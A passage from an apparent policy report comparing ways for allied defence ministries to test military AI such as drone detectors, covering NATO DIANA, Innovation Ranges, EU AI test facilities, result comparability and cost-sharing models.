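The partners probably stayed together for several reasons. Every navy needs the same measurement, and needs it again after a refit. The true direction of a target does not depend on national doctrine, so the partners have little to argue about. An alignment error is also less sensitive than a weakness in tactics, and the crew can often correct it quickly.

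A test bed for drone detectors could copy the central method, because an instrumented range can record where every drone was. But recordings of drones go out of date within months, whereas a compass bearing means the same today as it did in 1975. An enemy could also learn from a detector's errors which drones would get through, so partners would be slower to share records of those errors.

The European Transonic Windtunnel in Cologne is closer to a purpose-built joint test bed. Aircraft designers test small models in wind tunnels, but air does not flow around a small model quite as it does around a full-sized aircraft. The Cologne tunnel corrects for this by blowing very cold, pressurized nitrogen, which makes the flow much more like that around a real airliner. Such a tunnel is expensive to build and run, and no European country needed its own.

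France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed in 1978 to work on a shared wind tunnel. They founded a company to build and run it in 1988 and inaugurated it in 1993. Germany paid 38 per cent of the construction costs, France and the United Kingdom 28 per cent each, and the Netherlands 6 per cent. Germany paid more because it hosted the tunnel, but it received the same 31 per cent stake in the company as France and the United Kingdom, with the remaining 7 per cent going to the Netherlands. The tunnel also sells test time to aircraft makers, so a joint test bed can provide testing as a service too.

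The partners had a common industrial interest, since companies in several of their countries built parts of the same Airbus aircraft. They also shared a technical need that was unlikely to disappear during construction. An AI test bed could quite easily use the same formula for costs and ownership, and the same kind of independent company, but it would need a shorter timetable. The tunnel was inaugurated 15 years after the first agreement and was still useful because air still behaved the same way. An AI test bed designed 15 years before it opened would be obsolete, apart from its land and perhaps some of its instruments.

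Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, partners in the AUKUS security pact, chose to share a programme of tests instead of a building. In November 2024 they announced an arrangement for testing hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They planned to use one another's test facilities, share technical information and run up to six flight-test campaigns by 2028. The total budget was $252 million, or about $42 million per campaign if all six take place. The governments did not announce how they had divided it. It is too early to judge the outcome.

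The partners here were few, had worked together before and had a strong reason to share. American and Australian researchers had been flying hypersonic experiments at Woomera in South Australia since 2009. Each flight is expensive and may destroy the vehicle, so every partner gains from seeing the others' data. In 2024 the United States also relaxed its rules on exporting many defence goods and services to Australia and the United Kingdom.

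The arrangement could be a useful model for AI, because partners can pool money for a series of trials without first agreeing on where to build. But a few costly flights are easier to plan than a detector's quarterly retests, which continue for as long as it is in service. Campaigns also depend on each government's budget. The American budget line that covers AUKUS technology projects, NATO's DIANA network and other international research rose from $25 million in fiscal 2024 to a request for $125.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *International Innovation Initiatives*. That funding could fall just as quickly, which would make it hard to keep a permanent test staff.

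### Whether a pooled AI test bed exists

There was no public sign by early December 2026 that any group of allies had opened a permanent military AI test bed with pooled funding, though some had run smaller projects together. In 2018 the United States and the United Kingdom started a joint programme of academic research (described by Stanley-Lockman). For its first project, on teamwork between people and machines, they offered up to $3 million and £1.5 million respectively. In April 2023 the AUKUS countries held a joint trial in England in which drones and ground vehicles used AI to find and track military targets. Neither project gave the allies a shared place to test, because the research programme paid for scientists and the trial was a single event.

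NATO's new Innovation Ranges look more like joint test beds. Finland, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent on them in June 2025, according to the Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Finland prepared to host NATO Innovation Range* (2025). The five pilot ranges cover drones, cyber defence, communications, underwater systems and shallow-water operations. Four should be working by the end of 2026, while Italy's underwater range was still under construction in May, as Shephard Media's *All of NATO's innovation ranges may be operational this year* reported.

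The ranges test equipment that uses AI. Companies brought AI and autonomous systems to a Finnish event in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. After the first trials at Sēlija in Latvia, NATO (2026) reported that manufacturers from NATO countries and Ukraine can fly fast interceptor drones at high altitude there and test jamming in the open air.

But the ranges are a network of national facilities. NATO describes them as "nationally-led" and says their hosts make them available to allies. Latvia's range belongs to a centre under its defence ministry, which also buys drones for the country, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*. The plans for industry that NATO (2026) published in July mention the pilot ranges but no jointly funded test bed. The main new institution in those plans, the NATO Engine, is also a network, which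 matches companies with factories that have spare capacity.

The communications range comes closest to being jointly governed. Finland and Sweden lead it together, but they may not share a budget or have a board with votes. If they added both, they would have a joint test bed for military communications and could also test the AI that runs on them.

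## The case for linking national facilities into a network

Countries can also keep control of their own test sites and share only access, rules and some funding. They do not have to choose a host country or wait for a shared facility to be built, and if one site closes or fills up, testing can continue at the others.

A network also offers more variety than any single range. The country of six million could test its drone detector over forest in one country and over a harbour in another, then have a red team attack the software at a laboratory in a third. A developer would find it harder to tune a detector to all of these places than to one range's hills and birds. In return, the partners give up control, because a common office can decide which tests it will pay for but not how an owner equips or runs its site.

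### How DIANA links its test centres

NATO leaders agreed in 2021 to set up DIANA, which all NATO countries fund and govern, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2022). DIANA runs competitions in which it publishes a military problem, selects companies whose technology might solve it, and gives them grants, advice and access to test centres.

The centres are laboratories, test beds and outdoor sites, mostly at existing universities and research centres. They apply through their national defence ministries, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), and DIANA's board, which has one representative per member country, approves new sites. The process took Finland about a year, from spring 2023 to March 2024, as Defence Online (2024) reported. The network can grow fast because the sites already exist.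 It went from 90 test centres to 182 in a single step in March 2024, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), and now has more than 200.

DIANA's programme serves the companies it selects. DIANA received 3,680 submissions for its 2026 programme and took on 150 companies (NATO, 2026), or about one for every 25 submissions. One 2026 challenge, on military decision-making, was open only to companies that had their main place of business in a NATO country and were majority-owned and controlled by nationals of NATO countries. Universities, non-profit groups and public sector organisations could not apply, according to DIANA's *FAQ*.

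A selected company can receive up to €400,000, according to NATO's *Innovation Support Mechanisms*. Test centres charge fees, and companies can apply for extra money to cover them, according to DIANA's *Test Centres*. The common budget therefore helps to pay for tests, while the owners remain responsible for their sites. The budget could hardly cover the sites too, since DIANA's expenses in 2024 came to €24.5 million, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). Divided among its 182 centres, that would be about €135,000 each, too little to build or run a range. The auditors approved the accounts but told DIANA to comply fully with NATO's financial rules when managing the money it gives to companies.

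The scheme does help small companies test abroad. Cogitat, a British firm, used the Estonian Aviation Academy during its time with DIANA. Its technology rose from level 4 to level 7 on the nine-level scale of technological maturity, roughly from a component that works in a laboratory to a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

NATO publishes the centres' names and websites but not their capabilities, so it is hard to tell how many can test AI. In NATO's *DIANA Network*, a list of centres that joined in 2023 and 2024, only two names mention AI, one in Bucharest and one in Madrid, but names are a poor guide. The list also includes a computer vision laboratory in Luxembourg and three large American research organisations that work on military AI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. On the other hand, ten entries belong to a Flemish biotechnology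 institute, and two Slovenian laboratories specialise in welding and in pumps. The entries also differ greatly in size, with a single British one covering 15 of the defence ministry's ranges and test facilities, according to NPL (2024), the British national measurement laboratory. Judging by the list, perhaps a few dozen centres could contribute to an AI test, and far fewer could test a drone detector against real drones.

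Even a centre that specialises in AI may not suit a particular system. According to UPB's *Test Center*, the one in Bucharest offers a driving simulator based on real data, its own data sets, tools for explaining a model's decisions, and computing power. The maker of a drone detector could use the computing power and perhaps the explanation tools, but would probably have to bring its own radar recordings.

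DIANA's newest site, a "Living Lab" that opened in Gdansk in March 2026, comes closer to what a drone detector needs. The city's technical university runs it with one of DIANA's business accelerators and support from the Polish defence ministry. According to DIANA (2026), companies can leave equipment installed there, and one company can fly its drone against another's sensors. The site already has permission for drone flights. DIANA places it between the test centres, which check whether a technology works, and full-scale military exercises. Officers from Poland and other NATO countries can visit to see the products, but companies are the main users.

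### Whether a defence ministry can use DIANA

A ministry that wants to check a system before fielding it can use DIANA only indirectly. If the system comes from a company in the programme, DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service lets armed forces try it in an operational setting before they buy it in quantity. The service can also award follow-on contracts to companies in the decision-making challenge without another competition. By January 2026, Allies had adopted, or tested in operational environments, technologies from more than 25 DIANA companies.

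The ministry cannot use this route if it wrote the software itself or bought it from a large contractor outside the programme. It could still pay one of the test centres directly for a trial, but it would then be buying testing-as-a-service, and DIANA would have done little more than help it find the centre.

DIANA also serves a different purpose from a ministry's test office. It helps companies improve their products and find buyers, so a company normally chooses the test and receives the results. A ministry needs someone to look for reasons not to field the system, and to look again after each update. The country of six million could use DIANA to find a promising new detector but would need another arrangement for its quarterly retests.

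### What NATO has promised, and what exists

In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO promised "key elements" of an Alliance-wide system for testing AI, which would use DIANA's centres. It said that member countries need access to specialised laboratories and test facilities that can determine whether an AI application is safe and meets NATO's principles of responsible use. NATO also acknowledged that it needed to know more about the available services, their maturity and the supply of skilled testers. The public summary gives no budget or deadline.

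NATO leaders made more specific commitments in their *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (June 2025). Countries aim to complete testing and integration within 12 months of finding a promising product, half of the 24 months they allow for the whole adoption process. They will try to make test environments readily available and will consider funding some at an unclassified level, which would help small firms that lack security clearances. They also intend to recognize one another's certification standards more quickly, though only on a voluntary basis.

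The plan introduced the Innovation Ranges and a "NATO Innovation Badge" for products that have been through tests or exercises. It describes each range as a standing facility for continuous testing. But it leaves implementation to the member countries, warns them of possible financial implications, and does not set up a common fund for the ranges.

None of the five pilot ranges specialises in AI, but the Finnish range's first event, in December 2025, included AI-enabled decision support, according to the Atlantic Council. The Latvian range has been the busiest, with five test campaigns planned for 2026. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reported that seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, took part in the March campaign. The second campaign drew companies from ten NATO countries and Ukraine, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO accelerates counter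 drone testing and capacity*. In October 2026, Latvia also opened a national centre for testing AI and communications, with American participation (Militarnyi's *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation* (2026)).

The ranges look more useful to a defence ministry than DIANA does. NATO says their typical users include organisations seeking operational testing as well as companies. Latvia's campaigns are in March, May, July, September and November, which would almost fit the quarterly retests of the country of six million. But the host country decides who takes part in each campaign, so a ministry could not count on a place every time.

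NATO is also trying to connect testing with procurement. In July 2026 its leaders promised to link new experiments to pre-arranged contracting routes, so that a country can quickly buy what has worked. On 5 November NATO (2026) launched a marketplace for counter-drone systems. According to Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, it opened with 16 systems from five companies. The marketplace offers them as tested for particular scenarios, including protecting an area up to 3 kilometres across, such as an airbase, and a 20-kilometre stretch of border.

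The best argument for a network is probably that one trial could replace many national ones, if buyers trust the tests. But this applies mainly to products that several countries buy in the same form. For example, a ministry that retrains a detector on its own recordings soon has a version that nobody else has tested.

The European Union has a smaller military effort. The European Defence Agency, through which EU members cooperate on equipment, has long encouraged national test centres to work together. In November 2025 it held its first operational experimentation campaign, with autonomous vehicles, at an Italian army test centre near Rome that is also on DIANA's list. Here too, the common body organised the event and the national owner provided the site.

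### The EU's civilian AI test facilities

The EU has put much more money into a civilian network for testing AI. Since January 2023 the European Commission and national governments have supported four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. Each facility is a network of sites, such as laboratories, farms, hospitals and factory floors, in several countries. The four have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years, or roughly €40 million to €60 million each. The Commission pays about half through its Digital Europe Programme, and the participating countries and organisations pay the rest.

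Developers buy tests from these facilities. The maker of a weeding robot, for example, can choose a field trial from a catalogue and agree on a price with the site. Smaller firms generally pay less than the full cost because public money covers part of it, within the limits of EU subsidy rules.

This budget is about €44 million a year, nearly twice what DIANA spent on all its activities in 2024. All of it is for AI, and the sites can spend it on equipment and staff as well as on individual tests. The EU programme can therefore help its sites acquire what AI testing requires, whereas DIANA mostly helps companies use what its centres already have.

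Allied defence ministries could adopt a similar split. As an invented example, suppose a range needs a €4 million simulator to add virtual drones to a live radar signal. A common fund could pay €2 million if the owner paid the rest and reserved half the simulator's time for other members for five years. The partners would gain some influence over the equipment without owning the range. They would also have to plan for when the subsidy ends. The EU facilities' five-year funding runs out around the end of 2027, and a ministry that depended on such a site for quarterly tests would need to know who would keep it open afterwards.

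Civilian sites could do some military testing themselves, such as checking how well a vision model works in fog. They are less suitable for work involving secret recordings, radio jamming or weapons.

### Whether results from different sites can be compared

A network can give all its sites the same label without making their results mean the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a range flies 20 drones past the detector of the country of six million. The detector raises an alarm on 18 flights. On 12 of them, the alarm comes before the drone is within a kilometre, and on nine of those 12 the detector also names the right type of drone. Its score then depends on how the range defines a detection:

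| What the range counts as a detection | Flights that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm at any time | 18 of 20 | 90 per cent |
| An alarm before the drone is within a kilometre | 12 of 20 | 60 per cent |
| An alarm before the drone is within a kilometre, with the right type of drone | 9 of 20 | 45 per cent |

All three scores are correct, but a buyer who saw only the percentages might think they described different products.

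Even if the ranges agreed on a definition, their results could still differ by chance, because 20 flights is a small sample. A detector that finds 90 per cent of drones in the long run will find all 20 about one time in eight, and 16 or fewer about as often. Two ranges with identical methods could therefore report 100 and 80 per cent for the same software. Results also depend on the surroundings, since a coastal range has gulls and sea clutter that an inland one does not. The staff matter too, because a skilled pilot who flies low behind trees will give the detector a harder test than one who follows a straight line.

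Government institutes that evaluate advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have run into similar problems even when testing only software. Several of them formed an international network in November 2024 and have since tested models jointly without a shared facility, with each institute doing part of the work.

In the first exercise, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. These teams had the same published model and tests they could copy exactly, while allies who test a detector outdoors have many more differences to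 control.

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, in which institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Participants translated a common set of prompts, used another AI model to score the answers, and had speakers of each language check the scores. The speakers sometimes disagreed with the automated scores, and the amount of disagreement varied between languages. Later that year, the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. Testers have more settings to agree on with agents, such as how many attempts an agent may make at each task.

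The institutes' division of labour would suit allied armed forces. Each institute supplied fluent speakers that the others lacked, and all followed a common test design. For drone detectors, one country could supply recordings made in snow, another in a busy port and a third in a city, and all could run the same scoring software. The exercises also suggest that allies will learn more in the first few rounds about their own methods than about the system under test.

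NATO intends its Innovation Badge to make test results comparable. Countries have had no reliable common way to compare counter-drone systems and have often relied on sellers' demonstrations or on national tests run under different conditions, according to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026). The badge will rate a system from one to ten for each use, such as defending a border or a convoy. When one range runs a test, observers from other ranges will attend to make sure it follows the common method. Testers in Latvia are adapting that method from a European civilian standard, after working with the United Kingdom and the Netherlands to identify which parts suit military use, UK Defence Journal reported.

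Observers can check whether staff follow the procedure and can pass on skills from one range to another, but they cannot remove differences between sites, such as gulls on the coast and forest inland. A buyer can therefore infer little from a rating of eight about how a system would perform in a different environment unless the range also publishes the test conditions and the types of drone it flew. Countries may hesitate to share these details.

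Updates are a more serious problem for AI. NATO officials told the UK Defence Journal in May 2026 that a badge applies to the configuration the range tested. A company may be able to keep the badge after a minor update, but a significant change requires another test. NATO was still negotiating with its members over which changes count as significant. Retraining is hard to classify this way because it can change what a detector finds without changing the surrounding code.

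NATO planned to award the first badges in September 2026. Its innovation timeline, updated on 9 November, does not list any, but it also leaves out the marketplace NATO had launched four days earlier. There is too little experience so far to say whether the ranges will produce matching results.

Allies could check whether their test ranges produce comparable results by borrowing a method from measurement laboratories, which pass the same object from one to the next and compare their readings. The ranges could do this with one version of a drone detector that nobody may update. Each would fly the same types of drone along similar routes, as many times as it could, and send its raw records to the others. If the scores differed by more than chance and local conditions could explain, the ranges would need to correct their methods before relying on one another's tests.

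## What each route costs, and who pays for the facility

A country that buys tests pays for each one it orders, while a partner in a shared test bed owes most of its share of the facility's cost even in a year when it tests nothing. Which route costs less depends mainly on how often the country tests and how much of the facility's cost the seller includes in its price.

### A yearly cost model

The unit in this model is a test campaign, which is one series of trials on one version of one system. The country of six million retrains its drone detector every quarter, so it needs four campaigns a year. All values in the table are invented.

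| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Campaigns the country needs in a year | 4 |
| a | Yearly cost of arranging access to someone else's facility, such as negotiating agreements and clearing staff | €0.5 million |
| p | Price the seller charges per campaign | €0.25 million |
| F | Yearly fixed cost of a national test bed, including construction spread over its lifetime, permanent staff, data and upkeep | €20 million |
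| n | Number of partners in a joint test bed | 4 |
| S | One partner's share of the joint test bed's yearly fixed cost | €10 million |
| v | Running cost of one campaign at a test bed that already exists | €0.1 million |

The value of S is based on a rule of thumb that n partners multiply a project's total cost by the square root of n. Four partners together therefore pay twice the national cost, or €40 million, which is €10 million each.

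Each year, a country spends a + pq if it buys its tests, S + vq if it is a partner in a joint test bed, and F + vq if it has its own. For four campaigns, that comes to €1.5 million for buying, €10.4 million for a partnership and €20.4 million for a national test bed.

Buying and partnership cost the same when a + pq = S + vq. Solving for q gives the break-even number of campaigns, q∗:

q∗ = (S − a) / (p − v)

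With the invented values, the partner has €9.5 million a year in extra costs to recover and saves €0.15 million on each campaign, so it breaks even at q∗ = 9.5/0.15, or about 63 campaigns a year. To reach that number, the country of six million would have to test 16 times as often as it does now.

If all four partners tested that often, the joint test bed would have to run about 250 campaigns a year. A range with 40 usable weeks would need to run more than six a week, which is hardly possible with live drones and jamming. A joint range for live trials could therefore be hard to justify on cost alone, because its schedule could fill up before it ran enough campaigns to pay for itself.

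The hypothetical fixed cost is close to what governments actually pay. The British defence ministry pays QinetiQ an average of about £19 million a year for each of the 16 ranges and test facilities under its contract, although the sites differ greatly in size. Each of the EU's four civilian AI facilities costs roughly €8 million to €12 million a year. Four campaigns would cost €1 million, somewhat more than the $500,000 to $700,000 a year that the Pentagon spends on an average project to test a foreign product.

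### How much sharing adds to the cost

The square-root rule comes from weapons development. Under the rule, each of two equal partners pays 71 per cent of what a national programme would cost, each of three pays 58 per cent and each of four pays 50 per cent. Heuninckx (2008) reported in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* that the rule gives a reasonably good estimate of what a joint programme spends on research and development. He credited a 1980 study of multinational aircraft by Mark Lorell of RAND, an American research organisation. That study also mentions other formulas.

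Five British estimates fit the rule closely. They appear in the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by the UK's public spending auditor:

| Programme | Partners | Estimated joint development cost (national cost = 100) | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
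| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures are forecasts made when the government approved each programme. Nobody built the national alternatives, so we can't check what they would have cost. If officials already had the rule in mind when they made the forecasts, the match would be circular.

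There is little evidence on actual costs. *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration* (Lorell and Lowell, 1995) found far too little public data to compare joint programmes with national ones. Partners in large European projects often did not know what the others had spent, so they could not work out the total. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the expected savings rarely appeared. According to Heuninckx, some critics put a partner's saving at only about 5 per cent because they also count the cost of keeping old equipment in service while the joint project runs late.

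*Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that development took longer with more partners, which casts doubt on the idea that every extra partner makes a project less efficient. But the study measured time, so it doesn't rule out that extra partners raise costs.

Joint weapons programmes cost more for reasons that may not apply to a test bed. Bellais (2023), in *The future of cooperative programs in Europe, paradox of a hybrid market*, attributes the extra cost to national variants, a political division of the work and the lack of a lead country. The NH90 helicopter, for example, came in 23 versions. Many governments also insist that their own industry receive work worth as much as they pay in, a principle known as *juste retour*. Heuninckx cites estimates that it can add 33 to 100 per cent to a programme's cost.

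Partners in a test bed could make the same mistakes. Each might want the range to accept its own radar's data format, or demand that part of the facility be on its territory. In the Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending*, Keith Hartley, a defence economist at the University of York, says that partners in joint aircraft projects ask for duplicate flight test centres, among other things. He still expects each partner to pay less than it would alone.

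Good management can reduce the extra cost. *Magnitude of the Cost Structure of Defence Research and Development Programmes* (2018), an outside study for the European Commission, found that overruns were particularly high in joint programmes with no integrated public management or no single main contractor. Bellais names the Storm Shadow missile and the Boxer armoured vehicle as joint projects that went well. Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues (2013), in *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?*, advised the Pentagon to avoid joint fighters unless the participating American services had identical, stable requirements. A test bed for one kind of system, on one site and with one manager, might therefore cost less than the square-root rule predicts.

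The exact rule for how much sharing adds to the total cost makes little difference to the country of six million, which needs only four campaigns a year. If sharing added nothing, each of the four partners would pay €5 million, and the break-even point would fall to 30 campaigns a year. If sharing saved nothing, each would pay €20 million, and the break-even point would rise to 130. Even if sharing added nothing, membership would be cheaper than buying only with at least 19 equal partners.

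### Dividing the bill among partners

Partners split development costs equally in 47 per cent of the British joint programmes that the National Audit Office examined. In another 23 per cent, they paid in proportion to the number of vehicles, aircraft or other items they planned to buy.

The choice changes the bill considerably. Suppose that the country of six million accounts for 8 per cent of the four partners' combined economic output, and that the joint test bed runs 100 campaigns a year, of which the country uses four:

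| Arrangement | Fixed payment, € million | Cost of four campaigns, € million | Total, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, equal shares | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| Partner, share by size of economy | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Partner, share by use | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Customer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The other partners may object to the lower shares. Under the square-root rule, three partners would pay about €34.6 million for their own test bed. Admitting the country of six million would raise the total by €5.4 million, to €40 million. If that country paid only €3.2 million, the other three would be worse off than without it, unless it also brought something they needed, such as a stretch of coast or a large set of recordings.

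Governments sometimes pay a larger share of a joint project's costs than their share of the purchases in order to gain influence. The UK planned to buy 316 TRACER vehicles and the United States between 1,000 and 1,500, but the UK paid half the cost of the project definition phase to have an equal say. The UK paid only about 10 per cent of the cost of an early phase of the Joint Strike Fighter. The National Audit Office thought this was enough for limited influence. A small partner that negotiates a low share of a test bed's costs may also give up most of its influence over what the test bed buys.

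Shares based on use are also unstable. When Germany cut its Tornado order by 98 aircraft, the UK's share of the work rose from 42.5 to 47.7 per cent, and the partners had to renegotiate. If a partner in a test bed scrapped its drone detector, the others would have to pay a larger share of the fixed cost.

### Why low prices leave nobody to build the facility

In the model, a partner in a joint test bed saves the difference between p and v on each campaign, so the test bed's advantage depends on that difference. American law keeps it small because an ally must pay a range's direct costs, which are close to v, but not necessarily its overheads.

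Companies pay on much the same basis. According to PolicyRisk's *§4175 Use of Test and Evaluation Installations by Commercial Entities*, a copy of the relevant statute with a summary, a firm that tests at one of the Pentagon's major ranges must pay all direct costs, including any construction the range carries out specifically for that firm. The contract may add whatever indirect costs the Secretary of Defense considers appropriate, and the secretary may let the range's commander set the amount.

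If the seller lowers its price from €0.25 million to €0.12 million per campaign, the break-even point rises from 63 campaigns a year to 475. If the price equals the running cost, there is no break-even point. The customer then pays a + vq and the partner pays S + vq, so buying is cheaper at any number of campaigns as long as arranging access (a) costs less than a share of the facility (S).

This is a sensible price for a range that already exists, because the host built it for its own forces, an ally uses it in a week when it would otherwise stand empty, and neither side loses money. But an ally that pays only for a week's fuel and overtime contributes nothing towards a new range or the replacement of major equipment. In fiscal 2025 the American Missile Defense Agency received $530 million towards replacing two ships that carry instruments for missile tests, according to DOT&E's *Test and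 Evaluation Resources*. That covers one new ship, part of its radar and part of the second ship.

Much of the facility needed to test AI still has to be built. DOT&E says the Pentagon should invest in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where testers could connect real hardware and software to a simulated battlefield. It also reports a need for staff who can collect and analyse enough data to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. Customers that pay only the running cost of their tests don't help fund the new range or the additional staff.

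Economists call it a free-rider problem when people who can benefit from something without paying for it leave the cost to others. Hartley's *The Economics of Smart Defense* describes European allies' reliance on American defence spending this way. Its main example of a shared benefit is nuclear deterrence, which protects every ally at once and cannot be withheld from any of them. A test range is different because its owner can turn customers away and two customers cannot use the same airspace at the same time. Allies can free-ride on a range only because the owner sells access for less than the full cost.

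Suppose four countries have no AI test bed, and each values four campaigns a year at €12 million. If they build one together, each pays €10.4 million and gains €1.6 million. But if one country stays out and later buys its tests at running cost, it pays only €0.9 million, including the cost of arranging access, and gains €11.1 million. The other three then pay about €11.9 million each and gain almost nothing. If a second country also stays out, the remaining two would have to pay €14.5 million each, which is more than the tests are worth to them, so they don't build the test bed, even though all four countries would have gained from sharing one.

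A network of national facilities has the same weakness if its common budget pays only for links and test time. Members can then use one another's sites cheaply, but each owner still decides alone whether a new simulator is worth its full price.

### Making users pay towards the facility

The simplest remedy is a full-cost price, which includes a share of the fixed cost in the price of every campaign. Suppose a large ally builds an AI test bed with a fixed cost of €20 million a year and runs 60 campaigns of its own, while ten smaller countries run four each. Spread over 100 campaigns, the fixed cost is €0.2 million per campaign, which brings the full-cost price to €0.3 million. The country of six million people pays €1.2 million for its four campaigns and €0.5 million to arrange access, a total of €1.7 million. That is still far less than a quarter share of a joint test bed, partly because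 a single owner avoids the extra cost of building together.

The full-cost price depends on how busy the facility is. With only 50 campaigns a year, it would be €0.5 million, which might drive away more customers and push the price up again. Weapons programmes have a similar problem with small orders. In the European Commission's study, research and development makes up about 10 per cent of the cost of a programme for 750 to 1,000 armoured vehicles, but can reach 40 per cent for 50 large drones. Part of that difference comes from the technology.

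Shared facilities risk being under-used. According to the National Audit Office, few jointly owned research facilities existed in 2001, and those in operation tended to be under-used. Its examples were the European Transonic Windtunnel and the NATO research ship *Alliance*.

Owners can instead charge a yearly subscription and sell each campaign at running cost. If the ten smaller countries each paid €0.8 million a year, they would contribute the same €8 million towards the fixed cost as under the full-cost price. A country running four campaigns a year would still pay €1.2 million in total, but a fifth would cost it €0.1 million instead of €0.3 million. A ministry with doubts about an update would then have less reason to skip the test, which is a strong argument for subscriptions when AI systems change often.

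A subscription works much like the private clubs that Hartley suggests as a model for sharing military assets. People join a golf club because they could not afford their own course, and the club can keep out anyone who does not pay. Likewise, a test bed's owner could not let non-subscribers buy tests at running cost, because subscribers would soon cancel.

Under a guaranteed minimum purchase, a customer promises to pay for a set number of campaigns each year, whether or not it uses them. If the ten countries each guaranteed four campaigns a year for ten years at the full-cost price, the large ally could start building with €12 million a year guaranteed, €8 million of it towards the fixed cost. The Pentagon's purchase agreements for AI testing included no such guarantee for vendors.

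The customer takes on more risk in return. If the country of six million scraps its drone detector after three years, it must still pay for seven more years of tests. The agreement could let it use the remaining test campaigns for another system or sell them to another ally.

Guarantees also need penalties, because governments change their plans. In 1993 Germany cut its order for an artillery-locating radar from 28 to five. The National Audit Office reported that the cut raised the cost of each radar by 25 per cent, and that the partners needed 42 months to reduce costs and reapprove the programme. Hartley warns that international contracts are hard to enforce because no body has the powers over states that national courts have over companies. A deposit paid before construction begins would give the facility's owner more security than a promise.

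An American range could have trouble using any of these charges. The statute for allies does not list the cost of building the range among indirect costs, and the range could not easily save the payments for a new simulator. The rule for companies helps a little more, because a firm that needs a new structure has to pay for it. But the statute does not require later users to reimburse that firm, so companies have a reason to wait for another firm to pay for the structure.

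### Frequent retraining and cheap copies

More frequent retraining raises q and can make buying expensive. The country of six million would need 12 campaigns a year if it retrained its detector monthly, and 52 if it retrained weekly, which is close to the break-even point of 63. A ministry that updated five AI systems monthly would need 60. So even if prices stay the same, a country that has good reason to buy today could find a joint test bed almost as cheap in a few years.

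In the model, the test bed is a single facility whose owners pay for everything together. But some campaigns don't need a range, and allies can copy data and software for very little. Suppose €6 million of the €20 million fixed cost goes on recordings, labels, simulators and scoring software, and the other €14 million on the range and its staff. If four countries shared only the first part, it would cost them €12 million together under the square-root rule, or €3 million each. Each might spend another €0.1 million installing and protecting its copy.

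Each country could then test every new version on its own computers, at perhaps €10,000 a time, and buy four live campaigns a year from an ally. The table compares the yearly cost with that of the other two arrangements, in millions of euros:

| Retraining | Versions a year | Buy every campaign | Join a full test bed | Share data and software, buy four live campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 4 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
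| Every month | 12 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| Every week | 52 | 13.5 | 15.2 | 5.1 |

From about 18 versions a year, the mixed arrangement is cheaper than buying everything. But with weekly retraining, 48 of the 52 versions would go into service without a live trial, and the ministry would have to trust the simulator to catch their faults. The ministry could reduce this risk by reserving live campaigns for the largest updates and for versions that behave oddly in simulation.

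The €6 million is not a one-time cost either, because the data and simulators go out of date. DOT&E reports that America's main rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, detailed models of them. Even with its very large budget, the Pentagon stopped funding a simulation of its whole missile defence system in fiscal 2024, although DOT&E still considers the simulation necessary.

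Cheap copying also makes free-riding easier. When one ally uses a week on the range, the others cannot, but any number of allies can use the same recordings, and the direct cost of another copy is almost nothing. Charging only for the copy would recover none of what the owner spent on flying the drones and labelling the results, so the owner may prefer not to share the recordings at all.

Allies can avoid this by contributing in kind. In 2001 the British defence ministry estimated that the information it received through exchanges with other countries was worth about £280 million a year. It paid little beyond the cost of distributing its own research, which it had already funded for its own purposes. The ministry's joint research programmes cost around £40 million a year and brought in technology it valued at £200 million. Both valuations were subjective judgements by the ministry's own experts,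 so they are rough at best.

Countries with drone detectors could make similar swaps. One might trade 1,000 labelled flights over snow for 1,000 over a harbour, without a common budget. But the National Audit Office noted that exchanges mostly brought in background technology. Allies may readily swap older recordings but still have to pay someone to record new drones.

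## How soon each route delivers a test, and whether a stopgap helps

A ministry may wait weeks or years for its first test, a delay that the cost comparison does not include. A detector that the ministry retrains every quarter will go through new versions in the meantime. The wait depends mainly on which agreements the countries already have and whether the test site exists yet.

### The stages before a first test

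A country that buys a test from the United States needs an umbrella memorandum, and then a project arrangement for the system being tested. Its staff and data need security clearance, and the trial needs a slot in the range's schedule. Partners in a joint test bed need a founding agreement instead of a project arrangement, and then have to wait for the test bed to be built.

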